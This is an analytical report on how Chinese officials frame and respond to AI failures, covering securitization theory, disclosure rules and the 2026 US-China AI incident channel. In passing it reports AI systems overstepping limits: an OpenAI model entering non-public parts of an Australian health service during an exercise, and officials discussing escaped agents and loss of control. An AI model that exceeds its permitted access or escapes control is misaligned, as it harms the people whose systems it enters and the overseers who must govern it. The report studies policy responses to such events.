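The meeting between Xi and Donald Trump planned for 24 September probably softened some of Beijing's language. The ministry's replies to American claims of AI theft allow a rough comparison. In April, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and accused Washington of defamation and coercion. In September Mao also rejected such claims, but she referred to understandings between the two presidents and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

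The meeting can't explain everything, because other official voices were harsh in the same weeks. Bloomberg reported that on 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and set conditions for talks. Chen's warning about American models and Guo's attack on Amodei's essay both came less than two weeks before the two leaders were due to meet. If Beijing had only wanted to avoid offending Washington, it would have been strange to criticise an essay more strongly than a worm. The CCTV-linked account's call for a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition" helps to explain the difference.

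Responsible disclosure explains Beijing's reaction to WeWorm well, but not its reactions to the other cases. Tencent had blocked the worm before the public heard about it, so officials had no emergency to manage. A protest might also have discouraged foreign researchers from reporting the next flaw. But Beijing does not reliably give companies credit for caution. Anthropic itself announced the dangers of Mythos and restricted access to it, and Li treated the restriction as proof of monopoly. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion within days of discovering it, and the CAC's magazine wrote that the company had "admitted" it.

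The wish to praise Chinese models clearly influenced the account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which gives GLM-5.2 more credit than Hugging Face did. The company disclosed the intrusion at a convenient time for Beijing, on 16 July. That same day, CCTV asked the Foreign Ministry about a claim in The Economist that China's open-source AI was a "trap", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Hugging Face, an American company, explained that it had needed a Chinese open model when commercial ones failed. It was more useful to Beijing to present the incident as an American accident in which a Chinese model had helped than as an attack, particularly since China was not the target.

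WeWorm gave Beijing no such advantage. The flaw was in China's most important app, and an American team had found it with AI before Tencent did. Calif did not name the AI model it had used, so officials had no foreign developer to criticise. A loud complaint about the worm would also have told more than a billion users that strangers could have read their messages. Embarrassment may partly explain the ministry's short answer, although there is no direct evidence for this.

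The remaining explanation, the lack of Chinese victims, can't account for the restraint by itself, because officials condemned the Pentagon's reported plans and warned about Mythos when there were no victims either. But Beijing might not have responded as calmly to WeWorm if there had been victims. If the worm had spread before Tencent fixed the flaw, the government would have had to explain hijacked accounts to the public, and the police would have had a crime to investigate even if the release had been an accident. None of the four cases involved known harm in China that anyone had traced to a foreign model, so they don't show how Beijing would react to it.

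## Does the doctrine decide how Beijing reacts, or only how it explains itself?

The comprehensive national security concept seems to strongly affect which AI dangers officials monitor, but to have less effect on how they respond to a particular failure. Analysts disagree about how strong either effect is. Some think the doctrine drives behaviour because it trains officials to look for threats. Others think leaders use security language to rally support for things they already want. A third group thinks that economic development comes first and that Beijing manages AI much as it manages other useful but dangerous technologies.

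All of them rely on an idea of what it means to turn a problem into a security issue, and most take that idea from a theory European scholars developed in the 1990s.

### Securitization theory

The theory came from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they rejected the idea that security is simply an objective condition. They asked how political leaders get people to see an issue as an urgent threat to survival. E-International Relations, an academic website, describes the process in roughly these steps:

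1. A political leader makes a "securitizing move", which means presenting something as an existential threat to a thing people value, such as the state.
2. An audience accepts the claim.
3. The issue moves out of normal politics, so leaders can break the usual rules and take emergency measures.

The second step can fail. According to another essay on E-International Relations, the audience decides whether the move succeeds, however forcefully a leader speaks. The Copenhagen scholars also thought securitization should be avoided where possible, because it means that normal politics has failed to deal with a problem.

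By this standard, none of the AI cases of 2026 was fully securitized. Chen Yixin's warning about Claude Mythos came closest to a securitizing move, but no known emergency measures followed it. The audience is also hard to identify in a one-party state, where officials may matter more than the public. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* allows that officials can also securitize an issue by treating it as a threat in practice, without necessarily announcing it. A Chinese regulator who referred an AI failure to the MSS without saying so publicly would be an example.

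### Why China strains the theory

The original theory depends on a boundary between normal politics and emergency. Nyman (2023), in *Towards a global security studies*, argues that the theory's idea of security comes from European and American experience and fits China badly. Nyman read 140 Chinese speeches, laws and policy texts from 1926 to 2022 and found that the thing to be protected was the "party-state", whereas Western theory usually separates a state from the party that governs it.

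Nyman finds that under Xi, security has become a way of governing at every level, down to village committees. Under the doctrine, officials are supposed to prevent problems before they happen, so there is always something to guard against. Nyman calls the result "a permanent securitization of everything".

So the national security label need not signal an emergency. Officials might attach it to an inspection, a school lesson or a form that a chatbot company has to file. A foreign government that saw "national security" in a Chinese statement about an AI failure would learn little about how alarmed Beijing was. But routine security work can support very severe measures later. Nyman points out that the authorities drew on systems of control built in earlier years when they imposed the zero-COVID lockdowns.

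*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence of this routine use in AI policy. Guo and Zhang compared official Chinese, EU and US texts from 2023 to 2025. They used a program to measure how much more often two terms appeared near each other than they would by chance. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means the terms always appear together.

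| Closest terms to *anquan* in the Chinese texts | Score |
|---|---|
| stability | 0.242 |
| evaluation or testing | 0.226 |
| rights and interests | 0.225 |
| "threateningness" | 0.214 |
| filing | 0.196 |

The term closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. The Chinese list combines political concerns with administrative terms, much as Nyman's argument would suggest. The scores are modest and depend on which texts the researchers chose. *Anquan* also had more links to other words than any other Chinese term. This may partly reflect the method, because the program protected links to a few chosen words, including "safety", from deletion.

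### The case that the doctrine drives behaviour

Jude Blanchette, an American specialist on Chinese politics, thinks the doctrine rewards officials for seeing threats. In *The Edge of an Abyss* (China Leadership Monitor, 2022), he predicted that it "will incentivize paranoia over pragmatism" unless someone kept it in check. His best example is Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people southwest of Beijing. Its Party committee told local officials to guard against "color revolutions" (popular uprisings that Beijing blames on the West), to act as an anti-terrorist "moat" around the capital and to stop infiltration by overseas Catholic groups. Blanchette thought it highly unlikely that any of these threats would materialise.

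An official who misses a real threat may lose their career, while one who warns of an imaginary threat risks much less. Blanchette adds that since about 2018 the Party has set up national security commissions from the provinces down to the counties to monitor risks and investigate "hidden dangers". A county commission that inspected a hospital's new AI system would probably find some. Legarda and Drinhausen find that Beijing has added AI and three other domains since 2022, which fits this view because each addition gives more officials something to watch.

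Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, shows that policy can follow the doctrine's language quite closely. In October 2022 the Party congress called for better early warning of security risks, and seven months later the Central National Security Commission adopted its early-warning document. At the same meeting the commission approved a document on public education about security. Three months later the MSS opened a WeChat account and asked the public to help catch spies. Greitens concludes that Xi's remarks are "not merely rhetorical framing" and serve as a roadmap for policy. She also cites a crackdown on foreign firms, reportedly led by the MSS. The crackdown risked driving away investment, and Beijing would have had little reason to take that risk if it used security only as a slogan.

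China has treated accidents as stability issues before. Nyman cites research by Wang and Minzner on "stability maintenance" (维稳), a policy that grew in the 1990s and came to cover previously unrelated civil disputes and environmental accidents.

Still, this case has weaknesses. The Niangziguan plan shows what local officials wrote, but Blanchette doesn't report that they acted on it. A town risks nothing by listing terrorists and foreign priests in a plan. If a city called its own robotaxi fleet a danger to the state, investors might leave and superiors might ask who had approved the cars. Officials therefore have more reason to be vigilant about outsiders than about local projects.

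Greitens also found that the shift towards security risked confusing local officials. They have clear numbers for economic growth but few tools for pursuing national security and no good measure of success. She expects agencies to weigh growth and security differently, according to their jobs. The MSS and CAC lists of AI risks suggest the same.

An unlimited definition may even make officials less alert. Wang Yizhou, a professor at Peking University, warned in April 2022 that a growing list of security concerns could overwhelm ministries and lead to misguided national decisions. Blanchette, in a chapter for *The Life of the Party*, which Kardon (2025) co-edited, took Wang's main point to be that if everything is a national security threat, then nothing is. Wang's criticism is notable because, according to Nyman, Chinese scholars are reluctant to question official security policy.

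### The case that security language is a tool

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist at Lancaster University, gave the best-known version of this argument before ChatGPT existed. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The message worked well because China had long been anxious about its technology and the Party worried about the safety of its rule. Great-power rivalry added to both worries.

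A city government may hesitate to pay for a computing centre that could lose money, but if AI is treated as a matter of national survival, the city has a political reason to build it. Local companies also have a reason to buy Chinese chips even when foreign ones are better, researchers can make a stronger case for funding, and the public may be more willing to accept the cost. Zeng argues that Chinese leaders use security language to obtain this effort and support, whereas in the original theory it helps leaders obtain emergency powers.

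Nyman describes an older case that supports the general idea. In the 1990s, the authorities in Xinjiang cracked down on what they called "splittism". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government began calling the separatists terrorists and applied the term to the earlier unrest as well. By then the word had become much more useful for justifying the crackdown at home and abroad. Officials could relabel an old AI incident in the same way if relations with Washington got worse.

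Zeng warned that Beijing's security language might persuade people at home but could also push AI policy in an inward-looking, nationalist direction, which would hurt China's AI industry and the country's hopes of leading the field.

Zeng's later work makes it harder to believe that the language is only a tool. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) found that the chatbot's success made Beijing worry about ideology and regime security, as well as about falling behind. The government responded with rules on generative AI to preserve stability at home. In 2024 Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called these obligations "cumbersome" for Chinese companies (Arcesati and Creemers, paired commentaries in *Chinese Assessments of AI*). Burdensome rules are unlikely to rally an industry, so officials probably believed at least some of their own warnings.

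Beijing can also rally people without mentioning threats. Its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, called for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati interprets these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She reports that local governments have joined in even though many are short of money. The promise of growth may now drive much of the mobilization that Zeng attributed to security in 2021.

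A more general problem is that the tool argument is hard to disprove. Almost any official statement is useful to somebody, so one can always find a motive afterwards.

### The case that development comes first

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told AFP in September 2026 that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile" (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Gulf News, 2026). He said Chinese leaders consider AI enormously beneficial and manageable through regulation, and he thought their policy concentrated on harms that people and society already face. On this view, an AI failure is something like a car crash, which may lead to a recall or a new safety standard but doesn't make people give up cars.

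Zeng's work also supports this side. According to Forsyth, in *Book Review*, Zeng's book on Chinese AI argues that economic priorities drive policy more than security priorities do. The two arguments are compatible, since leaders could use security language to get the economic results they want. Zeng also argues that Chinese AI policy isn't a unified plan from the top, a claim Forsyth finds less persuasive.

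Others have reached similar conclusions about who makes the policy. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe a collaborative approach by central and local government rather than a purely top-down system built for control. Wu (2025) finds that local governments have been pivotal in experimenting with AI policy, and that technology companies increasingly act as co-regulators. If so, the people who deal with an AI failure first will often have a stake in keeping the technology running. The quick return of robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage is consistent with that.

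Arcesati disagrees with part of Tse's comparison. She writes that for the Party leadership, AI "is unlike any other general-purpose technology", because they expect it to raise productivity, improve government and strengthen China against its rivals. But Tse's comparison is about how leaders handle risk, not what they hope to gain. Leaders with such high hopes might be even more reluctant to halt AI after an accident than to halt an ordinary product.

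Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, raises an objection to the development-first view that is harder to answer. In his half of the 2024 commentary, he calls risk management "a first priority", particularly where AI might threaten the regime through undesirable content. Greitens also found that by 2023 official texts increasingly placed security ahead of development and described security as the precondition for growth. The development-first view explains Beijing's reaction to a stalled taxi much better than its reaction to a chatbot that criticises the Party.

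Tse acknowledged to AFP that recent jumps in capability, the growing automation of AI development and incidents that served as "warning shots" had moved AI up Beijing's list of priorities. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, went further and said that the cybersecurity effects of agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high among the Chinese government's biggest concerns".

The comparison with electricity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a government can treat the power grid as critical infrastructure while holding kettles only to ordinary safety rules. Beijing could likewise treat most AI failures as product faults and a few as dangers to the state.

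### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations for a case in which a popular Chinese AI agent corrupts patient records at several large hospitals and nobody yet knows whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

| View | What officials would probably do | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| The doctrine drives behaviour | Involve the security agencies early and look for hostile actors, even at a cost to the Chinese developer | They treat the case as a product fault from start to finish, although the harm is serious and the cause unclear |
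| Security language is a tool | Play the danger down, but stress it if a similar American agent fails | They publicly call the Chinese agent a security threat when this helps no policy or industry |
| Development comes first | Suspend the agent, order repairs and allow it back within months | They ban similar agents for years, although only one had the fault |

Outsiders could read the public statements and check whether the agent was back in use, but the security agencies might investigate in secret. Xu noted that AI safety problems in China don't go to court or go viral as they do in America. Costly decisions are better evidence than statements, because a government rarely halts a profitable product just for show. The most useful evidence would be Beijing's reactions to two similar failures a short time apart, one in a Chinese model and one in an American model.

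The cases support different answers. The return of the robotaxi permits fits the development-first view. The 2024 freeze, which followed protests rather than an accident, fits the view that the doctrine drives behaviour. The CAC magazine's flattering account of a Chinese model's role in the Hugging Face case fits the view that security language is a tool.

One way to reconcile these cases is that the doctrine makes officials watch AI closely, while economic goals usually limit what they do after a failure and politics influences how they describe it. The hardest test of this explanation would be a failure that was both politically dangerous and very expensive to stop, such as a leading Chinese model spreading false stories about Party leaders to hundreds of millions of users. No public case so far comes close to that.

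### A broad definition at home and a complaint abroad

Beijing defines its own national security very broadly but objects, in the 2025 white paper and in Chen's article, when other governments do the same. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China worries about others using "security" to restrict its technological development. His charge against Washington is close to the one Zeng makes against Beijing.

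Chinese officials could reply, with some justification, that American export controls hold back other countries, whereas their own doctrine mainly governs China. But Nvidia, a foreign company, lost sales when the CAC turned Chinese companies away from some of its chips.

The contradiction doesn't show which view is right. Officials who sincerely believe in the doctrine may think the threats to China are real and the threats Washington cites are excuses. Officials who use security language as a tool would hardly mind invoking security themselves while dismissing American security claims. Officials who care most about development want the chips.

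The doctrine gives Beijing a practical reason to be careful after an accident with a foreign model. If Chinese officials called an American company's mistake a threat to national security without evidence of intent, Washington could quote them when defending its controls on Chinese technology. No official has given this as the reason for Beijing's restraint in 2026, so this explanation is a guess.

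## What does a national-security reading change after an incident?

In a national-security reading, officials describe an incident as a danger to the state rather than an accident, a crime or a product fault. After an AI failure in China, such a reading would probably speed up reports to the leadership and slow news to the public. Chinese officials haven't publicly described a domestic AI failure this way, so the effects within China have to be inferred from laws and other emergencies. The diplomatic effects are easier to follow because Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026.

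### What the public learns

Chinese law is much stricter about telling the government than about telling the public. Network operators have only hours to report a serious incident to the authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies to notify people whose data has leaked, but a company does not have to do so if it has prevented harm, unless the regulator orders otherwise. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, requires governments to publish information about sudden incidents promptly and forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports.

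A national-security reading could bring in the Law on Guarding State Secrets, also revised in 2024. The law covers matters of national security and national interest, including science and technology, and state bodies decide what to classify. The revised version also protects "work secrets", which fall short of state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. If officials classified how an AI agent had entered a power company's control system, an engineer who explained it at a conference could be committing an offence. Some of this secrecy would be reasonable, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help the next attacker. But officials could use the same rules to hide an embarrassing mistake, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason applied.

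China already restricts information about software flaws without calling them state secrets. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may give an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a flaw in software used across the internet. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. A Chinese AI laboratory that found a dangerous fault would have good reason to tell the ministry first and foreign laboratories much later, if at all.

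Officials and companies can withhold information about an incident even without a national-security reading. Officials treated the Wuhan robotaxi outage as a technical failure, and five months later Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause. The authorities can also tell news outlets to use only the official account of any sensitive event. A security reading would add legal penalties for disclosing details and give officials a respectable reason to stay silent.

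The effect of a national-security reading on officials' fear of blame is less obvious. A mayor who has promoted an AI project has good reason to call its failure minor. But a mayor who suspected an attack might report it at once, because hiding a threat to the state from Beijing is riskier for a career than hiding a glitch.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about a SARS-like illness at his hospital. The next day the city's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia and said it had found no clear evidence that the illness spread between people. Police announced on 1 January that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they made Li sign a reprimand. The same day, the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish information about the virus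 without permission.

On 14 January the head of that commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003, according to internal documents that the Associated Press later obtained. The public learned on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, when the physician Zhong Nanshan said so on state television. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

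After officials concealed SARS cases in 2003, China's government built an online network so that hospitals could report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. But in Wuhan, local officials vetted cases first. The mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television on 27 January that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. In March, after Li had died of the disease, national investigators found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew their reprimand of him.

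The same pressures would exist after an AI incident. Police still use rumour offences against people who post about emergencies, so a nurse who warned colleagues that a hospital's AI system was giving wrong doses could be treated as Li was. Tight reporting deadlines help only if the people required to report can do so without asking permission. COVID-19 also shows that the system moves quickly once the leaders decide to act.

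The comparison with COVID-19 fails in several places. The early outbreak looked like ordinary pneumonia, and a few hospitals and laboratories held most of the evidence, whereas everyone can see when 100 robotaxis stop in the road. People abroad also use Chinese models and could discover the same fault themselves. An AI failure would most resemble the outbreak if it were subtle, for example if a medical model recommended doses that were slightly too high.

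A company can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, which nobody could do with the virus, though it can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Because attackers read the news, officials who withhold the details of a hacking method may be protecting the public, whereas withholding the news that a disease was contagious protected nobody. If officials suspected a foreign attack, the MSS would have further reasons for silence, such as protecting its sources.

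### Control at home

Regulators already require public chatbots to pass a safety assessment before release, though the tests focus on content. After a serious incident, they would probably add tests for hacking ability and for whether a model obeys its limits. This would make sense whether they blamed the incident on an enemy or a fault. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that Chinese and American officials should next discuss developers' duties before release.

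Stricter checks might be popular. According to the Gulf News report, AFP found broad support for tight regulation among people it interviewed on the streets of Shanghai. One pharmaceutical worker compared companies to drivers, who "would never say, 'I want all red lights'". But a handful of interviews is weak evidence of wider public opinion.

If an incident had a foreign link, limits on foreign tools would become more likely. Even without an incident, the government has already discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips and warned about relay services for American models. Officials could extend security reviews to more buyers, or tell state companies to remove foreign agents such as OpenClaw. These limits would burden Chinese programmers who prefer Claude, among others, and would improve security little if Chinese products had the same fault.

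The MSS would probably gain the most from a national-security reading. The Counter-Espionage Law lets its officers inspect an organisation's electronic equipment and programs during counter-espionage work, with approval from a city-level security chief. An AI company whose model caused an accident would normally answer to the CAC or an industry ministry, but if officials suspected espionage, MSS officers could inspect its servers. They might find an intruder that the company had missed. But engineers who expect MSS officers to read their incident report may write less in it, and other companies would then learn less from the failure.

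### Chips, models and the risk of a race

An incident would strengthen China's policy of self-reliance, which long predates any of these incidents. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought China was "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the Commerce Department had tightened its chip limits that week, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

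An incident would also strengthen calls for a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos. The gap between American and Chinese general models is fairly small. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the news site 虎嗅网, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in a ranking based on users' preferences, enough to win about 55 percent of direct comparisons. But because the ranking measures which answers people like, a model can score well without being able to break into a network.

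A Chinese Mythos wouldn't have to cause a race. Americans would lose nothing if Chinese engineers used it to find and repair flaws in China's power grid, and they would gain if the engineers reported flaws in foreign software to the manufacturers. But the same model can also find flaws to exploit, and a foreign government can't see which use its owner intends. Using password cracking as an example, Jia Zijian, the founder of a Singapore-based AI company, told AFP that Americans "would feel exposed" if China's capabilities were strong enough, and that China would be just as vulnerable if America's were strong and China lacked defences.

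Bessent made the American version of Zhou Hongyi's argument. According to AsiaOne, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Each side can sincerely call its own programme defensive while treating the other's as a reason to go faster. Secrecy makes this worse because governments plan for the worst version of what they can't see. Hoarding flaws for later use would also make it worse, since the other side would eventually find evidence of the hoard.

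### What Xi and Trump agreed

China and the United States agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held their first dialogue on AI on the weekend of 19–20 September, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that it took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

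Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States would establish an AI dialogue, hold its next round in November and set up "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

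Both governments published much the same text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The clearest difference was the name for the technology, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The two governments differed more when their officials explained what the agreement was for.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
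|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods | Absent from the official summary |
| Military use | Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans must take part in decisions | Xi says AI must always remain under human control |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No official definition |

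The last row matters most to anyone who has to use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

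EconoTimes also mentions that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted a call from Washington. Washington might have considered the event too minor to report, particularly if that meant admitting that an American model had entered a Chinese government system.

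Beijing has hinted at what it wants. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in early October by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that failed to report. The account argued that without notifications there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. This reasoning is close to an accident investigator's, and the proposal also resembles China's domestic system of grades and deadlines, which officials may find easier to extend than to replace.

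The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan thought the harder dispute was over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. He wrote that China would not let one side set the definition alone, and that Beijing hadn't said which agency would answer the phone. His account isn't official, but the choice of agency will affect what the channel can do. The Cyberspace Administration of China could discuss a faulty safeguard with American engineers fairly easily, while the Ministry of State Security would have to consider whether each answer revealed a weakness in a Chinese network.

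Wang also recounts a near miss that CNN had reported on 18 September. In the spring, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst realised that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was unfamiliar with the matter. Wang suspects that the episode led to the agreement, but he infers this from the dates, and neither government has linked the two. Whether or not it did, the AI error could have led to a fight between soldiers before anyone in Beijing knew about it.

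When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination "to guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's broader remark about human control, so the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's announcement.

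Neither Xinhua's nor AsiaOne's report of the meeting mentions a session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round as planned for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Beijing's view of a slowdown

Chinese officials accept that AI can be dangerous but still reject American appeals to slow its development. One reason is that Dario Amodei's plan would have kept the limits on China's access to chips. Another comes from the doctrine, since an official who takes seriously the white paper's warning about failing to develop will see a pause as itself a security risk.

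Washington wasn't offering a pause either. Gulf News reports that Trump, asked about the laboratories' calls for a coordinated slowdown, said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was also reluctant to add new guardrails for the same reason. Beijing's reply to Amodei therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a government proposal that slowed both countries equally and left out chips. Under such a proposal, each side would need a way to check on the other, and a national-security reading makes inspectors harder to accept.

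### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also been building its own forum. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested the city for its headquarters. In an exchange reported in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (Sputnik, 2026), a foreign reporter questioning the Foreign Ministry on 28 September 2026 described the organization as recently founded. The reporter said that China had long favoured a broad multilateral approach, including ethical rules, while the Americans preferred a limited one based on safety and alerts, and that the new US-China channel looked more like the American idea.

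Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. The ministry called that dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The two approaches can coexist, but they suit different purposes. The UN can help poorer countries obtain AI and agree on principles, but it would be a slow place to raise an urgent question, such as whether an American AI agent inside a Chinese bank's systems was there on purpose.

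A national-security reading also gives Beijing an answer to American coalitions. When a reporter asked on 16 November about a new agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "封闭排他的小圈子" (closed and exclusive small circles), according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

### Crisis channel or suspicion

Tsinghua University scholar Sun Chenghao told AFP before the September summit that the two powers increasingly share a realistic view of the risks, which makes cooperation more urgent. He also said China fears that others will use "security" to restrict its technology. Both points are probably right, and a single incident could strengthen both the sense that cooperation is urgent and China's fear of restrictions.

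The September agreement supports the first point. AI moved from trade talks to a leaders' summit within a week, while the MSS was warning about American models and the CAC was discussing escaped agents. An issue that officials treated only as a product fault would hardly have reached Xi and Trump. Events in the following weeks support the second point. Washington tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts expected the new limits to test the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Chow reports that former American officials have also promoted the AI talks as a way to learn about Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". A Chinese security official who read that would hesitate to share an incident log.

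A channel also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The AI channel has a similar weakness because the first dialogue took place within trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt discussion of incidents.

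Cooperation is most likely when the first evidence is technical and both sides can examine it, for instance when a developer hands over its logs within hours. It is also more likely when the same fault threatens American and Chinese networks, because then neither side gains by keeping quiet. Starting with an incident in a third country would be easier than starting with one inside China. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggested beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

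Suspicion is more likely when a foreign model reaches critical infrastructure, the developer is slow to explain, and the incident comes during a dispute over chips or Taiwan. Each side would then have to decide whether to trust the other's account before it understood what had happened in its own systems. Prior agreement on thresholds for contact would help most in this case, because officials could contact the other side routinely, without first deciding whether it had caused the incident or was also a victim.
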